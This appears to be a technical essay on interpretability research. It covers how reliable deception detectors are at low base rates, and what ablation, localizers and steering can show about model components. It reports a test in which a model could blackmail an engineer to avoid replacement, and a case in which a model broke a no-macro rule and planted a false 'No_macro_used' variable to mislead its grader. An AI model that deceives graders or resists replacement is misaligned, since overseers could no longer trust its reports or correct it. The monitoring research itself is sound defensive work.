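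Some explanations are harder to dismiss. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation of its activity read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The measure still missed many cases in the same test. It flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the written reasoning did, and explanations of tokens next to a written suspicion often showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

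### When the state is rare

The states that worry safety teams most may occur in only a tiny share of conversations. Suppose a detector for deception, which could be a probe or a labelled feature, is active in 80% of conversations in which a model deceives the user and in 0.1% of the others. Its Bayes factor is 800, far above Jeffreys' threshold for strong evidence. On a test set in which half the conversations are deceptive, the probability of deception when the detector is active is

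$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.5}{0.80 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 0.5} \approx 99.9\%$$

If the model deceives users in one conversation out of 10,000, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.0001}{0.80 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 7\%$$

Of a million conversations, 100 are deceptive, and the detector is active in 80 of them. It is also active in about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only 80 of the roughly 1,080 conversations it flags are deceptive.

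| Share of conversations that are deceptive | Probability of deception after an alarm | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 125 |

Brain decoders have the same limitation. Weiskopf describes a study in which Wager and colleagues used a pattern of brain activity to distinguish painful heat from painless warmth, with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity (the share of painless cases it classified correctly). If half the stimuli are painful, a positive result means a 93% chance of pain. If only one in 100 is painful, the chance is 12%. The area under the curve does not depend on how common a term is, so it cannot be used to detect this problem.

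The calculation also assumes that the researchers know the false positive rate precisely. Suppose they tested 1,000 honest conversations and the detector was active in one. The measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. If one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, the probability that an alarm is real could be anywhere from about 1% to 76%. Collecting more examples of deception would not narrow this range much. The researchers need many more honest conversations, which are easy to obtain and should come from the setting in which the detector will run.

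A detector can still be very useful for finding leads even if 93% of the conversations it flags are false positives. It reduces a million conversations to 1,080, few enough to read, and keeps 80 of the 100 that matter.

### What a second sign adds

Someone who reads the flagged conversations is looking for a second sign of deception. Suppose the model tells a customer that an item is in stock, although its own search of the database showed that none were left. Let $A$ be the detector's alarm, $B$ a contradiction of this kind, and $X$ deception. The combined Bayes factor is

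$$\frac{P(A, B \mid X)}{P(A, B \mid \bar{X})} = \frac{P(A \mid X)}{P(A \mid \bar{X})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, X)}{P(B \mid A, \bar{X})}$$

The last fraction compares how often the contradiction appears in real alarms with how often it appears in false ones. If the two signs are independent within deceptive conversations and within honest ones, this fraction is the Bayes factor for the contradiction alone.

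Suppose contradictions appear in half of all deceptive conversations and 1% of honest ones, in which the model misread the database. Suppose also that half of the deceptive conversations with an alarm contain one. The results for a million conversations depend heavily on how often contradictions appear in the false alarms:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector active | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
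| Both signs, if contradictions appear in 1% of false alarms | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Both signs, if contradictions appear in 40% of false alarms | 40 | 400 | 9% |

The second row assumes independence. The third could occur if many false alarms came from customers asking the model to play a dishonest shopkeeper. The role-play would activate the detector and lead the model to contradict the database, without deceiving anyone. In both cases, requiring both signs misses 60 of the 100 deceptive conversations, compared with 20 for the detector alone.

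Two readings of the same activations are rarely independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported their written explanations. This agreement is a useful check on the explanations, but if the model is only writing fiction about deception, both methods may be detecting the deception in the story. Two probes trained on the same examples also tend to share mistakes, as do readings from neighbouring tokens.

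The text of a conversation is not fully independent of the activations either. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". Explanations of its activations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The false variable is good evidence by itself. But the activations at those tokens depend on the code the model had just written, so an explanation might describe how misleading the code looks rather than why the model wrote it. A more independent test would be to give the model the same task and state clearly that nobody will grade it. If the variable disappeared, that would support the claim that it was meant for a grader.

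In people, self-reported feelings can serve as an outside check on a decoder. Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, trained classifiers on brain activity recorded during experiments that induced emotions, then applied them to people at rest. The decoded states varied with people's mood and personality, and predicted the feelings they reported at the time. This agreement is informative because the participants could not see the classifiers' output.

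A language model's reports about itself are harder to use. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added activation patterns for chosen concepts to Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In those cases, a probe for the concept and the model's report could agree because the injection caused both. Lindsey also found that models represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly than usual even when told not to think about it. An instruction not to deceive customers might therefore activate a deception detector in an honest model and also prompt the model to mention deception.

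Asking the model afterwards whether a conversation was a test has other problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model may work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model may lie. A denial would be especially weak evidence against deception, since deceptive and honest models would both deny it.

Researchers can measure how far two signs depend on each other by counting how often the second appears among false alarms from the first. This gives $P(B \mid A, \bar{X})$ directly. When a state is rare, almost all of a detector's alarms are false, so a large sample is quick to collect. In the example above, reading 100 false alarms would be enough to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 40%.

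## What lesions, ablation and steering add

A component whose activity reliably signals deception can be used for monitoring, but that reliability isn't enough to infer what the component does. To find that out, researchers have to change the component and observe how the model's behaviour changes, in addition to measuring how the component responds to different text.

### Two halves of the evidence

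The philosopher Carl Craver argues that experiments should work in both directions before we call a part a component of a mechanism. Changing the behaviour should change the part, and changing the part should change the behaviour. If "do" marks whatever the experimenter sets, the two halves of the evidence are

$$P(\text{activation} \mid \text{do(task)}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{do(component)})$$

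Brain scans and prompt contrasts estimate only the quantity on the left, and estimating the one on the right requires an intervention. A lesion damages tissue, ablation removes a component's activity (often by setting it to zero), and steering pushes activity in a chosen direction.

A part can be active during a task and contribute nothing to it. The sweat glands in people's palms become more active when they do mental arithmetic under pressure, but people who put antiperspirant on their hands can still do the arithmetic. Even a part that is both active during a task and necessary for it may not perform the task. The heart also speeds up under pressure, and stopping it would end the arithmetic, but only because it would end everything else the person does too. An intervention is therefore much more informative if it harms one task and spares others.

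People with damage confined to the brain's language areas have serious trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others believe, according to work cited in *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024). Researchers cannot choose where a brain injury occurs, but they can switch off any unit in a language model.

Interventions are less useful for inferring a brain's or model's state from its activity. Ablation can show that a unit is necessary for deception, but if the unit is necessary for every task, its activity is no evidence that the model is deceiving anyone.

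### A language network in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a localizer that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain:

1. They ran 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words through a model.
2. For every unit in each layer's output, they calculated a t-value, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by its standard error.
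3. They called the 1% of units with the highest t-values the model's language network.
4. They set those units to zero, retested the model on three sets of language tasks, and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units.

Removing the language units lowered the average score of ten models on the language tasks from 73.3 to 44.8, while removing random units lowered it only to 70.9. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B normally continued "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing random units did not change this, but removing the language units made the model repeat the word "fool".

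A much smaller ablation, of the top 0.125% of units, also lowered the average score, to 61, but the effect varied widely between models. Removing that share from Gemma 2B (46 units) lowered its score from 70 to 45, while removing it from Llama 3.1 8B (163 units) lowered its score only from 77 to 75.

These results add the causal evidence that a contrast lacks, but they do not show that the damage was specific to language. The units did respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand a question on any subject, so they could not check whether its other abilities had survived, as neurologists can with patients. The units might be a language network, or all of the model's abilities might depend on them.

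### Could a few outlier neurons explain the damage?

Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and merely rounding their values can ruin a model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that selecting neurons by differences in activation is likely to pick out these outliers, and that setting them to zero puts the model in a state it never normally enters. The resulting damage would then be weak evidence about language. Hanna and colleagues did not test this explanation themselves.

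The objection needs some refinement, because a t-value does not depend on a unit's scale. These invented units show what can still go wrong:

| | Average on sentences | Average on non-words | Standard deviation | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| The same unit, 20 times larger | 60 | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| Large, steady unit | 100 | 99 | 0.5 | 22 |

A unit does not rank higher just because its activity is 20 times larger. But a unit with large activity that hardly varies can reach the top because of a tiny difference between sentences and non-words. The third unit's activity differs by only 1 between the two, but the ablation changes it by 100. Replacing its activity with its average, 99.5, would be a fairer test.

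Random units are a weak control for this problem. If a model has five critical outliers, a random 1% of its units will miss all five about 95% of the time.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used the same kind of localizer on seven models, but contrasted grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones for 67 points of English grammar. When they ran the localizer separately on two halves of the sentences for each point, 63–95% of the selected units were the same. They then ran a sham contrast between two sets of grammatical sentences. If the localizer selected outliers regardless of the contrast, it should have selected the same units again, but the overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly the level expected by chance.

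Setting the selected units' activity to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was also larger than for random units when the researchers replaced activity with its average instead, which answers Hanna and colleagues more directly.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of the objection. The earlier experiment is still open to it, because a sham contrast contains no real difference for a large, steady unit to pick up, whereas sentences differ from strings of non-words in many ways. The effects also varied widely, from a drop of 0.8 points in DeepSeek 7B to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently a grammatical contrast picked out the same units and how much damage removing them did, so a very repeatable localizer can still find units that hardly matter.

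### Localizers for mathematics and beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers from neuroscience. One contrasted hard sums with easy ones. The other contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph or map, to find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. Averaging their scores over the ten models in each experiment gives:

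| Units set to zero | Language tasks | Mathematics questions | Questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 37.5 | 64.9 |
| Top 1% for that localizer | 44.8 | 34.3 | 60.0 |
| Random 1% | 70.9 | 35.7 | 60.1 |

For beliefs, the localizer did no better on average than choosing units at random. AlKhamissi and colleagues emphasise that a few models did show the expected pattern, such as a larger drop on harder mathematics questions. With ten models and small effects, some would probably show it by chance.

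Two of the original team then worked on a larger test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). It covered 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with three sets of questions for each ability. The researchers removed the 1% of units that the localizer ranked highest, the 1% it ranked lowest, or a random 1%, drawing the random set 15 times per model. Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than both controls on any of the six sets. On one set of mathematics questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. The units found by the mathematics localizer also mattered more for questions about beliefs than those found by the belief localizer.

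Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by t-value, so the bottom units, which they call the least active, were those with the strongest preference for the control condition. This makes the result less strange than it sounds, because a unit that responds strongly to easy sums may well help with mathematics. Activations in these models can be negative, so a unit that goes from −1 on easy sums to −10 on hard ones also ranks at the bottom.

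Units with negative activations can matter. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), 63% to 72% of the neurons identified as specific to English had a negative average activation on English text. Experiments that replaced their activity suggested that these neurons help the model switch from English to another language. A search for neurons that are often positive on English would have missed them.

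The mathematics localizer's failure to find units specific to mathematics is harder to explain away. The localizer contrasts hard sums with easy ones, which differ in the size of the numbers and the length of the answer, and neither has much to do with geometry or probability. The ablation revealed a familiar problem, that the contrast had picked up the wrong property.

### Choosing units by their effect

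Researchers can also select units by estimating how much each one affects the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. If $a_i$ is a neuron's activation on the original problem, $a_i'$ is its activation on the alternative, and $m$ is how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative one, the neuron's estimated effect is

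$$(a_i' - a_i) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two problems and the answer is sensitive to that activity. Sweat glands would not score highly, because changing their activity would not change the answer.

They did this for 46 tasks in six large models, took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the alternative problem. They then measured the effect on all the other tasks:

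| Neurons chosen for a task in | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These neurons mattered for other tasks in the same domain as the one used to select them, and much less for tasks elsewhere. This is more informative than an effect on the selection task itself, which would be expected. Models without their language neurons made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason, a specific impairment that the sentence localizer could not demonstrate.

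Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people or objects instead of taking part in reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, though GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

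Hanna and colleagues had reached a more mixed conclusion with smaller models. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it receives activity from a different input. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas ablation tests whether it is necessary. Circuits for different grammatical tasks shared few connections (a median of 15%, compared with 11% between grammatical tasks and tasks such as recalling a capital city). But a circuit for one grammatical task performed other grammatical tasks better than non-grammatical ones. Whether a model appears to have one language network can therefore depend on whether researchers compare the circuits' connections or the tasks the circuits can perform.

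### Selective units in image networks

Researchers asked whether selective units matter before these models existed. In some cases, such units clearly do. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a scene-classification network in which removing a single unit that responds to snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%.

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews earlier work with less clear-cut results. Removing a unit selective for one class of image sometimes reduced accuracy on a different class, and gains on some classes could offset losses on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Several teams found that networks with more selective units did no better on new images, or did worse.

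Leavitt and Morcos thought ablation could not settle the matter, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it. They changed the training instead. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that treats every class alike and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then trained networks with a penalty on the average index. In one network, selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change of only 2%. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse.

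So a network can classify images well with few selective units, which undermines the argument that a selective unit must be important because the network could not manage without such units. The selective units in an ordinary network may still contribute to its performance, since a network trained under a penalty may solve the problem in a different way.

### When an intervention misleads

An ablation can miss an important component if another takes over. If either of two units can produce the right answer, removing one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Hu and colleagues describe a case in mice planning a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to normal, because each side could restore the other. When they silenced both sides, the activity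 did not recover in time.

In language models, too, later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant. Testing components in pairs or groups is one way to find those that compensate for each other.

Suddenly silencing a region can also make it seem indispensable when it isn't. In zebra finches, silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary problem, so the birds can learn to sing without it. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate disruption to the sudden loss of normal input to downstream circuits.

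Ablating a component of a language model is like suddenly silencing part of the brain, because the rest of the network has no chance to adjust. A permanent lesion gives the brain time to adjust, so the equivalent would be to keep training the model after the ablation. If its performance quickly recovered, the model had been using the component but could do without it.

Very large activations can also distort ablation results. Researchers often rank sparse autoencoder features by how much worse the model predicts text when they remove each one. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same activations and checked whether the top-ranked features reappeared. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

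The cause is that up to 99.9% of the variance in some models' activations lies along one direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from several features whose other parts cancel out. Suppose the activity is 100 along the dominant direction and 0 along another, and two features share the work:

$$(50,\ 10) + (50,\ -10) = (100,\ 0)$$

Removing the first feature leaves (50, −10), which halves the dominant activity and introduces a value of −10 that was never in the model's activity. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the cancelling part of a feature reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. Such a feature scores high for importance because of how the autoencoder divided up the activity, and another run would divide it differently.

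Removing the dominant direction before training largely solved the problem. In the affected models, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 4–40% to between 73% and nearly 100%. Two Gemma models had little of the problem to begin with, so researchers need to check each model for it.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a clean, specific effect does not show what a component does. Suppose removing an attention head makes a model worse at identifying who received a gift in a story. The head might find the name, pass it to the part that writes the answer, or suppress the wrong names. In each case, removing it would cause the same drop in accuracy. Hu and colleagues say a component has "causal relevance" if it affects the behaviour, and distinguish this from its causal role, the operation it performs.

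To identify a component's role, researchers can say in advance what operation they think it performs and which later quantities should change if they are right. For example, if an attention head finds the name the model should answer with, replacing its activity with activity recorded on a story about Mary should make the model answer "Mary". If the head suppresses wrong names, removing it should make those names more probable and have no effect when the story contains only one name. These predictions differ, so the experiment can rule out at least one account.

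*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for counterparts in language models of the subtypes of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. One method removes components and uses a classifier trained on clinical data to identify which subtype the model's output resembles. The other derives a steering direction for each subtype from the difference between the model's activations on patients' speech and on healthy people's speech. The components behind different subtypes overlapped heavily, and the steering directions were very similar. The two methods agree, but their results are closer to showing that damage to these components disturbs language than that each component has a separate role.

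### Describing a feature by its effect on outputs

The labels discussed so far describe the text that activates a feature. Researchers can instead describe what the feature does to the model's output, by forcing it on and recording which words become more probable. For a direction $d$ and activations $h$, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where $c$ sets the strength as a fraction of the size of the existing activity. A quicker method calculates how $d$ would change the scores of possible next words if it went straight to the model's output, though this ignores everything that later layers do with it.

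The input and output descriptions of a unit often agree. In an image generator that Feucht and Bau describe, removing twenty units that were active on trees erased more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures. Switching on units for doors added doors to buildings but not to the sky, so an output description can depend on context, just as an input description can.

A neuron's selectivity for a concept can also fail to match the effect of activating it. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for the single neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris. Forcing one of them on made the output worse without making the model write about the concept. A direction computed from the whole layer did turn a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. The neurons that Huang and colleagues tested showed a similar mismatch.

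For a feature that is active on passages about scams, the difference could be crucial:

| What activates the feature | What happens when researchers force it on | What its activity may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Passages about scams | The model makes false claims | The model may be about to deceive |
| Passages about scams | The model warns the user | The model may be about to help |
| Passages about scams | Nothing specific | The text is about scams |

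All three features would receive the same label from their activating passages, and inferring a state from that label would be badly wrong for the second. The input description is still needed alongside the output description. A feature that causes false claims when forced on might also be active throughout honest conversations, too weakly to have any effect, so a monitor still needs the Bayes factor.

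The steering strength $c$ matters for the same reason. Wu and colleagues found that the effect on the intended concept peaked at low to intermediate values of $c$, then fell as the output deteriorated. If a "deception" feature's activation never goes above 5 in real conversations and the feature makes the model lie only at 50, the experiment shows that the feature can cause lying, but not that it does so in normal use.
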